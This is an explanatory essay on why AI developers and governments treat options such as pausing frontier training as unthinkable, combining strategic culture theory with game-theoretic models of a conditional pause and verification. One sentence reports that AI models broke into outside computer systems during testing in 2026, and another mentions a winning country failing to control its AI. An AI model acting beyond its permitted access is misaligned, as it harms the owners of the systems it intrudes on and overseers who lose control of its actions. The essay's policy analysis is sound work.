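# How AI developers and governments narrow the set of admissible deployment and restraint options

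## What it means for a strategic option to be unthinkable

Governments and companies choose among fewer courses of action than they could carry out. Some options never come up in discussion, and others do but everyone present treats them as out of the question. Scholars of security policy have studied this narrowing since the 1970s, mostly in relation to nuclear war. It now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because a small number of companies, and the governments that oversee them, decide which powerful systems to build, release or hold back.

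On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in an essay that the company would put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it acquires its general abilities from a large body of data. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay is also partial, because smaller-scale research inside the company continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Yet in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

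Both the delay and the pause are restraint options, meaning choices not to train, release or use an AI system, or to do so later, more slowly or under limits. An option is *feasible* if the actor has the physical, technical and legal means to carry it out. A feasible option is *considered* if decision-makers raise it and compare it with others. A considered option is *admissible* if the actor's norms, rules and shared beliefs allow it as a serious choice. (Decision theorists instead use "admissible" for an option that no other option dominates.) An option is *unthinkable* when it is feasible but either nobody raises it or the actor's norms or beliefs rule it out.

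By these definitions, a full stop at Anthropic is feasible, whatever Amodei called it. The company could leave its chips idle, and he added in the same sentence that it would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Amodei considered a stop and found it inadmissible. Anthropic chose the six-week delay, which was feasible, considered and admissible. No single company can bring about a pause by every AI company in the world, so that option is not feasible for Anthropic, though it might be for the American and Chinese governments acting together.

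The word "pause" can refer to two different options. A unilateral pause means stopping or delaying regardless of what rivals do, and a conditional pause means doing so only if rivals verifiably do the same. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi interpreted Amodei's worry about authoritarian states as being about a pause that China did not join, and wanted him to say plainly whether a pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. The request is fair because someone can rule out a unilateral pause and still welcome a conditional one.

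### Four ways an option drops out

Sometimes an option is never rejected because nobody raises it. For example, a planning meeting may set a training run's start date, budget and share of the chips without anyone asking whether to start the run or pause. Because this kind of exclusion leaves little trace, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tells analysts to look for the claims about cause and effect that are consistently missing from a community's writing, as well as those it keeps repeating (Johnston 2023, in *Caveat Emptor*, a briefing on the uses of the concept of strategic culture).

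A norm can forbid an option that somebody does raise. Part of Amodei's objection to a pause relies on such a norm. His claim that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" is, at least in part, about what a responsible company may let happen. Norms can also exclude the opposite choice. Representative Greg Casar wrote in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," and he has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. For anyone who holds Casar's view, building such a system is not an option.

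Routines exclude options less visibly. If no step in a routine calls for a decision about stopping, someone has to interrupt the work on their own authority. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported on a routine, described by OpenAI in August 2026, that does include stopping. When OpenAI's monitoring turns up a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt is therefore enough to halt work that an engineer would otherwise have to argue for stopping despite the schedule.

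People also dismiss some options because they agree that those options would achieve nothing. In AI, the main belief of this kind is the race assumption, which holds that rivals will press ahead whatever one does, so restraint only gives them the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a safety framework that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards, contains a version of it. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The race assumption is a claim about how other people will behave, so evidence about them could overturn it, whereas evidence alone might not overturn a norm. Not every company acts on the assumption. When OpenAI held back some of its training in August 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety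 standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune, *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*).

### Snyder on the Soviet Union

Much of the theory behind these distinctions comes from American strategists' work in the 1970s on how a nuclear war might stay limited. In their scheme, the United States would fire a few weapons at selected targets and spare the rest, leaving the Soviet Union with a great deal still to lose. Soviet leaders would see this and answer in kind, and fear of something worse would keep both sides within bounds during the war, which strategists called intrawar deterrence. But if Soviet leaders did not recognise a small strike as restraint, or did not believe that a nuclear war could stay small, the United States would gain nothing by holding back.

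In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Jack Snyder (1977) traced a distinctively Soviet approach to strategy to historical, institutional and political causes, and argued that American doctrines conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. He was disputing the general assumption among American analysts that their Soviet counterparts understood deterrence much as they did. Soviet decision-makers might therefore not observe American notions of mutual restraint in the choice of targets and weapons, and a limited reply could be inadmissible to them even if it was feasible.

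Snyder called the source of such differences strategic culture, by which he meant all the ideas, trained emotional reactions and "patterns of habitual behavior" concerning nuclear strategy that a country's strategists share and have learned from teachers or by copying one another. Kuznar, Heath and Popp (2023) quote this definition in *Strategic Culture*, a review for the US Joint Staff. More generally, strategic culture is the set of lasting shared beliefs, habits and ranked preferences through which a security community judges strategic choices. People pick it up through training and work, without having to decide to adopt it.

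Snyder attached three caveats. The evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Even deep beliefs may change slowly as technology and other circumstances change. Doctrine was also only one influence on Soviet conduct in a nuclear crisis, and the temptations and constraints of the situation might matter too. This last caveat is a large concession, because it means that leaders under pressure may do something their training had taught them to reject.

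Later work supported the reading of the doctrine more than it could support the forecast. *Soviet Concepts and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War* (Warner, 1989), another RAND study, found that Soviet writers were interested in limiting nuclear use, for military and political reasons, but rejected the idea that a nuclear war could be fought in a highly limited way. Soviet operational doctrine also continued to lean strongly towards striking first. This is evidence about what Soviet officers wrote and planned, but because there was no nuclear war, it can't show what their leaders would have done in one.

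### Three generations of the theory

Scholars who took up Snyder's concept disagreed about what a strategic culture is. The early work is usually divided, following Johnston, into three generations.

Colin Gray, like Snyder, belonged to the first generation of strategic culture scholars, which flourished in the late 1970s and the 1980s. *Strategic culture as context* (Gray, 1999) defends his view against later critics. It argues that culture is the context of all strategic behaviour, and that it includes both the ideas, attitudes, traditions and habits of mind that a security community passes on and the behaviour that expresses them. Gray compared scholars who separate the ideas from the behaviour to a doctor who thinks that people have entirely separable bodies and minds. German leaders may fail to live up to German ideas about strategy, but those ideas have still shaped them.

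The theory is circular if it treats conduct as part of culture, because culture then cannot explain conduct and no observation could count against the theory. Gray admitted that some of his early writing had come perilously close to this, but replied that culture helps an observer understand behaviour and was never meant as one cause among others. This is a persuasive description of why nobody in a room thinks to raise an option, but it gives a researcher no way to find out that culture was not the reason.

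Bradley Klein, the second generation's best-known writer, was more suspicious of the public language of strategy. In a 1988 article on American power and its alliances, he argued that elites use this language to justify the policies they prefer and to keep alternatives out of public debate. If he is right, leaders may privately consider options that they publicly treat as unthinkable. A leader who calls a pause impossible, for example, may have staff working on a plan for one. Johnston objects to this generation's approach because a justification for a decision does not explain why anyone made it.

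Johnston's own work in the 1990s narrowed the concept so that it could be tested and proved wrong. In this third sense, a strategic culture starts from the answers people take for granted to three questions: how frequent conflict is in human affairs, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. The answers produce a ranking of strategic choices that the people who hold it see as uniquely realistic. A community that answers "high" to all three, which Johnston calls hyper-militarist, should rank the use of force near the top and accommodation near the bottom. A researcher can then check whether decisions follow the ranking, and whether something else explains them better, such as standing procedures, domestic opposition, a leader's personality or an adversary's moves. Being testable gives this version a clear advantage for studying excluded options. It also guards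 against speaking of "Chinese" or "American" strategic culture as if a country had only one and could never change it, a habit Johnston warns against.

### What an organisation professes and what guides it

Strategic culture in Snyder's sense belongs to a national community. Organisations also have cultures, made up of the assumptions, routines and standards that their members learn and take for granted. Kuznar and colleagues describe a military academy that teaches fighting in mass formations, so its graduates choose large formations in war. They treat national culture, organisational culture and material considerations as influences on any strategic decision, whose relative weight researchers have to establish case by case. They also cite the political scientist Christopher Twomey, who judged the research on competing organisations within a state more logically consistent and better supported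 than the research on whole nations. This is encouraging for research on AI companies, which are organisations and have had little time to develop anything like a national tradition.

What an organisation professes may differ from what guides its choices. Johnston coded classical Chinese military texts, compared them with the decisions of the Ming dynasty, and found two strategic traditions. Officials professed a Confucian preference for virtue over force, but their decisions followed the view that force settles disputes. Gray, who disagreed with Johnston about most things, accepted that a strategic culture may consist largely of idealised beliefs rather than "real guides to action".

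Anthropic's safety framework shows how hard it can be to tell whether a commitment would guide a company's choices. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Some of that document plainly guided the company's work. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic withdrew the commitment to pause in February 2026, before its models reached the higher levels at which, by its own account, it might have been unable to supply the safeguards alone. So nobody can say whether the commitment would have guided a choice once it became hard to keep. The company gave its reasons openly, and a change of policy does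 not prove that the earlier one was insincere.

The critic thezvi goes further and accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to satisfy California law and another "for real". Anthropic does keep separate compliance documents, and its main policy mentions them. But their existence settles little, because staff could consult either document when a deadline is close. Better evidence would be occasions when people followed a written standard even though doing so hurt the company.

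### The capability-based account

A capability-based account offers a simpler explanation for much of this, without special beliefs or habits. It explains a decision by the actor's material means (such as money, chips and staff, rather than what its AI systems can do), its rivals' means and the incentives that these create. On this account, a company declines to pause because its rivals are months behind and it would lose customers and its lead. Any other company in the same position would do the same, whatever its founders believed. Companies should therefore show more restraint as their lead grows and less as it shrinks. One of Anthropic's commitments from February 2026 fits this prediction well. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay development as needed until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

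The Soviet case also has a material side. In the early 1960s the Kremlin judged that some 200 intercontinental missiles would deter the United States. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) links that judgement to a weak economy and limited missile production. An observer unaware of these constraints might have attributed the judgement to a peculiar philosophy of deterrence. James Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became US defence secretary, thought "soft" non-rational factors and "hard" economic and technological constraints had together produced the Soviet posture (National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). How much the soft factors add has long been disputed. In *Culture Clash*, Desch (1998) judged that cultural theories may supplement theories built on power and interest but are unlikely to replace them.

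A cultural account explains a decision by the actor's norms, identity, routines or shared assumptions. It is most useful where the material facts leave room for more than one choice. For example, when two companies with similar means and similar rivals choose differently, the difference is hard to explain by capability. But if a company drops a cherished principle as soon as a competitor catches up, that counts against the cultural account.

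### Who the actors are

The central actors are the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, but people within a company disagree about what is open for discussion. After AI models broke into outside computer systems during testing in the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 tech industry employees signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). Investors may push companies to move faster. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, whereas Amodei has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* interprets the gap as a sign of investor pressure to release models quickly. Another possible explanation is that Amodei thinks a long wait is acceptable only if rivals have to wait too.

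Defence ministries matter as users of AI, and Snyder and Gray set out to explain their planning habits. Regulators and legislators, unlike companies, can bind all the competitors in a country at once. Courts may become involved too. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* links to a story about a lawsuit that seeks to stop AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. A statute or court order removes the legal means for a training run that a company had regarded as ordinary business, making it infeasible without having to change anyone's mind about what is reasonable.

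## How a missing option changes the outcome of a game

A company has one option fewer if a court forbids a training run, or if nobody at a planning meeting mentions a pause. When a company continues because it could not pause or never thought of pausing, an observer learns nothing about its attitude to pausing. But an observer who knows only that a pause was feasible will probably conclude that the company rejected one. In a game, each side's best move also depends on what it expects the other to do, so if one side overlooks an option, the other may have to act differently too.

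### From the feasible set to a choice

A filter, Γ (gamma), selects the considered set, Γ(F), from the set of feasible options, F. The actor then picks the option it likes best among those in Γ(F) that are also admissible. Standard economic theory assumes that people consider every feasible option, which implies that anyone who picks x when y was available prefers x to y.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) dropped that assumption in *Revealed Attention*. Someone using a search engine, for example, may pick the best result on the first page and never see a better one on the second. The paper's only restriction on the filter is that removing an option the person had not noticed must leave the considered set unchanged, so Γ(F) = Γ(F without x) whenever x is not in Γ(F). It calls a filter with this property an attention filter. Unawareness produces one, because people who do not know that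 an option exists cannot react when it disappears. Deliberately examining only the few options that seem worth the effort also produces one, as does a rule of thumb such as looking only at the three cheapest suppliers.

This mild restriction makes it possible to infer some of a person's preferences from their choices. Suppose a person chooses x, but switches to something else when an unchosen option y is removed. They must have noticed y, because otherwise removing it would have changed nothing. Since they noticed y and still chose x, they prefer x to y.

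Often the evidence gives only part of the answer. Masatlioglu and colleagues offer an abstract example that is easy to apply to AI. Suppose a company can release a model fully, release it to a limited group or delay it. It chooses the limited release when all three options are available, and also when the only alternative is a full release. It chooses a full release over a delay, but a delay over a limited release. One explanation is that the company likes delay best but overlooks it whenever a full release is available. Another is that it likes delay least but overlooks the limited release when a full release is unavailable. Both explanations fit all four choices, and the only preference common to both is for a limited release over a full one.

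A company that always does the same thing is even harder to interpret. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that if a person's choices never reverse in this way, an observer cannot tell whether the person compared every option or considered only the one they chose.

People also rule out options that they know about and may even like. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. A guest at a garden party may hope that the host will offer them the most comfortable chair, but would not take it unasked. Sen treated such cases as a choice in two steps, in which people first narrow the menu to the options they permit themselves and then pick from those. Managers who feel bound to protect shareholders might likewise be relieved if a regulator ordered a delay that they would never order themselves.

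Self-imposed limits can mislead an observer who infers a company's preferences from its choices. Suppose a company has a rule against choosing the least cautious plan available. Offered a release with no testing, light testing or full testing, it picks light testing. Removing the no-testing plan makes light testing the least cautious, so the company switches to full testing. An observer would correctly infer that the company had noticed the option of no testing, but would be wrong to infer that the company liked it less than light testing, because the company may have liked it best and ruled it out.

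### Players who see different games

Deleting the moves that a player has not thought of is not enough to analyse a game correctly, even though the player cannot choose those moves. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012) explain why in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*. In their example, two friends are choosing between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Each would rather go together than alone, but he prefers Bach and she prefers Stravinsky. She would most enjoy a Mozart concert in a distant town, which she can reach only if he lends her his car. If he lent it, they would both go to Mozart, which he quite likes. So if he keeps it, she can infer that he expects something better, which can only be Bach with her, and she goes to Bach.

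Now suppose that the Mozart concert is in town but she has not heard of it, and he doesn't mention it. She can infer nothing from his silence because she doesn't know there was anything to mention, so either concert is a reasonable guess. Deleting Mozart from her options correctly lists her moves in both versions of the story but misdescribes her reasoning in one of them.

Being unaware of a possibility also differs from giving it zero probability. In another of their examples, an adviser who shares the decision-maker's interests, and who would lose a lot by lying, recommends an unexpected policy. A decision-maker who knew of circumstances that would justify the policy, but had given them zero probability, will conclude that they have arisen and take the advice. One who had never conceived of those circumstances will conclude that the adviser has behaved irrationally and ignore the advice.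 AI companies could differ in the same way when a rival opens its data centres to inspectors. Managers who had considered and dismissed a conditional pause could recognise the gesture as an offer, while those who had never thought of one might take it for a publicity exercise.

A player's knowledge therefore determines both which game they think they are playing and how far they think it has progressed, as Schipper (2023) points out in *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness*. In *Games with Unawareness*, Feinberg (2020) accordingly describes a single situation with a collection of games that represent how each player sees it, how each thinks the other sees it, and so on.

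In Feinberg's first example, Alice and Bob both know every available move, but Alice wrongly thinks that Bob has not heard of one of hers. If each knew what the other knew, they would settle on an outcome with a payoff of 2 each. If Alice's extra move did not exist, they could reach an outcome with a payoff of 3 each. Alice expects Bob to play for that outcome and plans to use her supposedly secret move to get 4. Bob anticipates this and protects himself, so they finish with 0 for Alice and 1 for Bob, both worse off because Alice was mistaken about what Bob knew.

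A missing option can produce restraint as well as racing, depending on which option is missing. Feinberg considers ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither defected. Under standard reasoning, both players defect in every round and earn nothing. But suppose each believes that the other has never thought of defecting, and that a single defection would make the other aware of it. Both then cooperate for nine rounds, each earning 2 per round, and defect only in the last.

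People who benefit from someone else's unawareness have a reason not to correct it. Feinberg describes a coffee-shop owner who notices roadworks on his baker's delivery route. If he warns her, their contract lets her deliver a day late at the full price, and he loses 2. He expects to break even if he says nothing, so he doesn't warn her. Bradley Klein argued that political elites do something similar by keeping alternatives out of public debate.

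Players may not learn of the missing option from experience either. According to *Self-confirming Games* (2017), a pattern of play is stable only when both the players' behaviour and their understanding of the game have settled. That understanding can settle while it is still incomplete. Two companies that race every time will never see a rival honour a conditional pause, so they would not get the idea from their own experience.

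### Two labs and a conditional pause

Suppose two AI companies, or labs, each decide once whether to race or stop. The numbers here are invented and stand for how much each lab values each outcome. If both race, each gets 1. If both stop, each gets 3, because they avoid the dangers of a race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Game theorists call racing a dominant strategy in this case. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, though both could have had 3. This is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

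Commentators often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between rival states formally. In its model, countries can pause only unilaterally, and a country that pauses while its opponent races falls behind, so every country cuts its safety work to the minimum. The lack of a joint pause is only part of the reason. Each country's score is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, and accidents do not affect it. The countries would therefore gain from a joint pause only if that multiple were greater than one.

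In the two-lab game, both labs gain from shared restraint, so a third option can make a difference. This option is a conditional pause, in which a lab stops work but watches its rival. If the rival races, the lab finds out with probability v and starts racing too, and each gets 1. Otherwise, the rival gets 4 and the lab that paused gets 0. The rival's expected payoff from racing is therefore v × 1 + (1 − v) × 4 = 4 − 3v, and the expected payoff for the lab that paused is v × 1 + (1 − v) × 0 = v. If neither lab races, both get 3.

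| First lab's choice | Rival races | Rival stops | Rival pauses conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 4 − 3v, v |
| Stop | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Pause conditionally | v, 4 − 3v | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

(The first number in each cell is the first lab's payoff and the second is its rival's.)

A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither lab would gain by changing its own choice alone. When both labs pause conditionally, a lab that keeps to the pause gets 3 and a lab that secretly races expects 4 − 3v. The pause is therefore an equilibrium when 3 ≥ 4 − 3v, or v ≥ 1/3. It can hold even when detection is far from certain, because a lab that cheats loses 2 if it is caught and gains only 1 if it isn't.

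Gan (2026) found almost the same threshold in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models a pause between two countries in more detail. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1. A 32% chance of detection is enough to remove the temptation to cheat. But Gan warns that a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that fears what a successful cheat could do may want much better detection than it takes to remove the temptation.

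Mutual pausing is not the only equilibrium in the two-lab game. A lab that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and only v by pausing conditionally, so two labs that expect the worst of each other will both race. What each does depends on trust. Let p be the probability, in one lab's estimation, that its rival will pause conditionally, and let 1 − p be the probability that the rival will race. Pausing conditionally is then worth 3p + v(1 − p), and racing is worth (4 − 3v)p + (1 − p). Pausing is at least as good when

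3p + v(1 − p) ≥ (4 − 3v)p + (1 − p).

Multiplying out and subtracting 3p from each side leaves v − vp ≥ 1 − 3vp. Collecting the terms in p gives 2vp ≥ 1 − v, so the condition is

p ≥ (1 − v)/(2v).

If monitoring catches 80% of cheats, a lab should pause as long as it sees at least a 12.5% chance that its rival will also pause. The required chance rises to 50% if monitoring catches half of cheats, and to 75% if it catches 40%. If it catches only a third, the lab should pause only if it is certain that its rival will, and below that rate it should not pause even then. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses the term "minimum trust thresholds" for such figures. In this game, better inspection lowers the threshold, so inspection can partly replace trust.

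When v is above 1/3, the choice between racing and pausing conditionally is a trust dilemma, in which shared restraint and a shared race are both equilibria but everyone prefers restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, already has this structure. Its argument depends on the race being extremely dangerous, which makes restraint so much better for both sides that imperfect verification would be enough. Readers who doubt the danger can still reach a similar conclusion from the conditional pause if they think both sides would gain something from restraint and monitoring works reasonably well.

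One lab's failure to think of an option can determine what the other lab should do. A rival that has never thought of a conditional pause compares only racing and stopping, and therefore races. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival has thought of the idea. Then p is at most 0.4, even if every lab that thinks of a conditional pause would choose one, and at 50% detection the lab should race. If the rival reasons the same way, both labs may race even though both have thought of the pause and would honour it, because each, like Alice, has misjudged what the other knows. Either lab would gain by bringing the idea up, unlike the coffee-shop owner, who gained by keeping quiet.

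### Three explanations of the same race

Suppose that an observer sees both labs racing. The table gives three situations in which a lab would do so.

| Explanation | Chance of detecting a cheat (v) | Believed chance that the rival pauses (p) | Options the lab compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification is too weak | 0.2 | 0.9 | Race, stop, pause conditionally | Race |
| Trust is too low | 0.5 | 0.2 | Race, stop, pause conditionally | Race |
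| The option is missing | 0.8 | No view | Race, stop | Race |

With weak verification, the lab expects about 3.2 from racing and 2.7 from a conditional pause. It trusts its rival almost completely, but would rather cheat because it gains so much from racing in secret. This is a capability-based explanation, since the strength of verification, v, depends on inspectors, sensors and how easily a company can hide a training run.

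With low trust, monitoring is good enough to sustain a pause, but the lab doubts that its rival will join one. It expects a payoff of 1.3 from racing and 1 from pausing. The doubt fits a capability-based account if managers formed it by studying the rival's resources and incentives, or a cultural account if they picked it up from colleagues who all say that nobody ever stops. The race assumption amounts to setting p at zero, which makes racing the better choice for any v below 1. How well the evidence about rivals supports so low a figure is a separate question.

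If the labs race because the option is missing, the cause is cultural. The lab leaves the conditional pause out of its rival's options as well as its own, which returns it to the original game, where racing is the dominant strategy however much it trusts the rival. Good inspectors would make no difference, because nobody in the lab has asked what inspectors could make possible. A norm that forbids pausing leads to the same behavior, although managers then know which option they are refusing. In every case the labs race and each gets a payoff of 1. The method in *Revealed Attention* cannot identify the cause, since it needs a choice that changes when the menu changes, and these labs have only ever raced.

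Further evidence could show whether weak verification or low trust keeps a lab from pausing. Suppose that a binding public commitment by the rival's owners made a lab certain of its rival's good faith without improving inspection. A lab held back by low trust would now pause. A lab with a 20% chance of detecting cheats would not, because racing against a rival that is sure to pause would still give it a payoff of 3.4, compared with 3 for pausing. Better inspection is a less useful test because it could lead either lab to pause. Raising v from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, lowers the trust threshold from 0.5 to 0.125, so the low-trust lab in the table would pause without trusting its rival any more than before.

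To test whether the option was missing, someone has to raise it without adding any other reason to take it. If the lab then changes course, it had failed to pause because it overlooked the option. But the person who proposes a conditional pause usually gives the lab other reasons to accept it. A proposal from the rival increases p, and a proposal from a government may come with inspectors, who increase v. A question from a board member or an outside researcher would be a cleaner test. To find out whether a norm, rather than an oversight, had excluded the option, the questioner could ask whether managers would accept a pause that somebody else imposed on both labs, as the guest would accept the chair from the host.

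Written records also help show why an option was missing. If minutes show that managers rejected a conditional pause because they expected rivals to hide their training runs, the managers did not overlook the option, and weak verification was probably the reason they rejected it. Minutes that never mention a pause are weaker evidence that nobody considered one, because people may discuss sensitive plans without writing anything down.

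Some employees of AI companies have considered restraint that depends on what others do. Those who petitioned for a coordinated slowdown wanted the US government to back an international framework for it, Axios reported, and said that competitive pressure prevented any one lab from slowing down alone. A failure to consider this option therefore cannot explain their position, and it is unlikely to explain Anthropic's, since the company's own policy makes some delays depend on what competitors have. The petition does not show whether weak verification or low trust is the greater obstacle, and it reveals little about the meetings in which managers set training schedules.

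### What two players, fixed payoffs and one round leave out

The AI race has more than two participants. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models it with two states, on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. This simplification leaves out more when applied to companies. If a lab has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil a pause by racing, each must be about 84% likely to pause for there to be an even chance that all four do. A regulator who binds all the companies in a country reduces the number of separate decisions on which a pause depends, so companies have a reason to want regulation even when they trust most of their competitors.

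Fixed payoffs leave out disagreement about how dangerous the race is. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how bad each state believes a loss of control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. If both states think it would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither thinks so, both race. Between these cases, the model has one region where both pause if each trusts the other, and another where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

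A similar change to the two-lab game would let shared restraint hold without inspectors. If a lab thought that racing alone was risky enough to be worth 2.5 instead of 4, it would not want to race against a rival that had stopped. A race could therefore also happen because the people in charge are not very worried. An observer who assumes that the table shows their actual payoffs could wrongly attribute the race to a lack of trust.

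Monitoring in the two-lab game is also free and never raises a false alarm. If false alarms set off a race in 10% of pauses, mutual pausing would be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise from 1/3 to 0.4. Cost also limits how much monitoring is possible, since nobody will pay more for inspection than a pause is worth to them. In Gan's main example, the deal is worthwhile at the start, but doubling the cost of monitoring would prevent the countries from agreeing.

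A one-round game with a fixed v gives the same answer on every date, so it misses how time can work against a pause. Gan assumes that chips continue to accumulate while development stops, so a country that breaks the agreement later can move faster. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stood still. Two years in, it would need less than six. By Gan's formula, inspectors who would catch 32% of cheats in time at the start would catch only about 17% after two years. Keeping the detection rate up requires ever more spending, and after about 19 months neither country would find the pause worth the expense. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months.

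Repeated interaction can also help, because a firm that expects to face its rival again has something to lose by racing now. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. When it is high, the firms can sustain a safe pace but not a permanent race. At intermediate levels both are possible, as in the two-lab game with adequate monitoring, even though there is no treaty or inspectorate and each firm cares only about its own profits. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but it doesn't guarantee that firms will choose restraint when the danger is intermediate.

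Restraint of this kind depends on firms seeing each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deployment, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival can respond. Requiring companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do would shorten that period, and so could slow a race without limiting training runs.

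## The belief that rivals will not stop

In the two-lab game, a lab that is sure its rival will race should race too. On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to the United States: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). At an event that day, he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). His opinion matters because he manages the relationship with China on AI, as he told a congressional committee (Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

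### How restraint comes to look like surrender

Bessent's remark condenses an argument that restraint amounts to surrender because the rival is trying to win, a lead would be decisive, and no agreement can bind the rival. Each of these three premises rules out different options.

| Premise | What it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is trying to win | Slowing down first and hoping that the rival follows | A conditional pause, or a delay shorter than one's lead |
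| A lead is decisive | Any delay longer than one's lead, and letting the rival go first and catching up later | A conditional pause, or a delay shorter than one's lead |
| No agreement can bind the rival | A conditional pause, or a treaty with inspections | Slowing down first, or a delay shorter than one's lead |

Someone who accepts all three premises can still support measures that slow neither side and measures that slow only the rival, such as limits on chip sales. American policy in the autumn of 2026 was consistent with this. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent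 described a dialogue in which the two governments would also exchange methods for testing models before release, but the dialogue included no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)).

As the table shows, none of the premises rules out a delay shorter than one's lead, so the conclusion is too strong even if they are all true. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to compete fiercely, wrote in 2024 that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make AI safe.

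*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the premise about a decisive lead the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI systems do most AI research, better systems will produce still better ones, and the leader will keep pulling further ahead. The leader could then develop weapons and defences that neutralise its opponents' forces, including their nuclear weapons, at little cost. Writers on the subject call this position a decisive strategic advantage.

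A lead of a few months might matter a great deal if AI capability grows quickly. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. But the follower will still reach the leader's present level in six months, so the lead is decisive only if the leader uses it to disarm or constrain the follower before then.

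The argument also assumes that the country that wins the race will control the AI it builds, since otherwise that AI could still defeat it. Supporters often leave this premise unstated, but Amadori and colleagues treat it as central to the dominance doctrine.

### Who makes the argument

American politicians of both parties have talked about AI as a race for years. In a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both, and also quotes Sam Altman asking at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A congressional commission had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work. Obsolete's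 *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind that recommendation threadbare. More recently, Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

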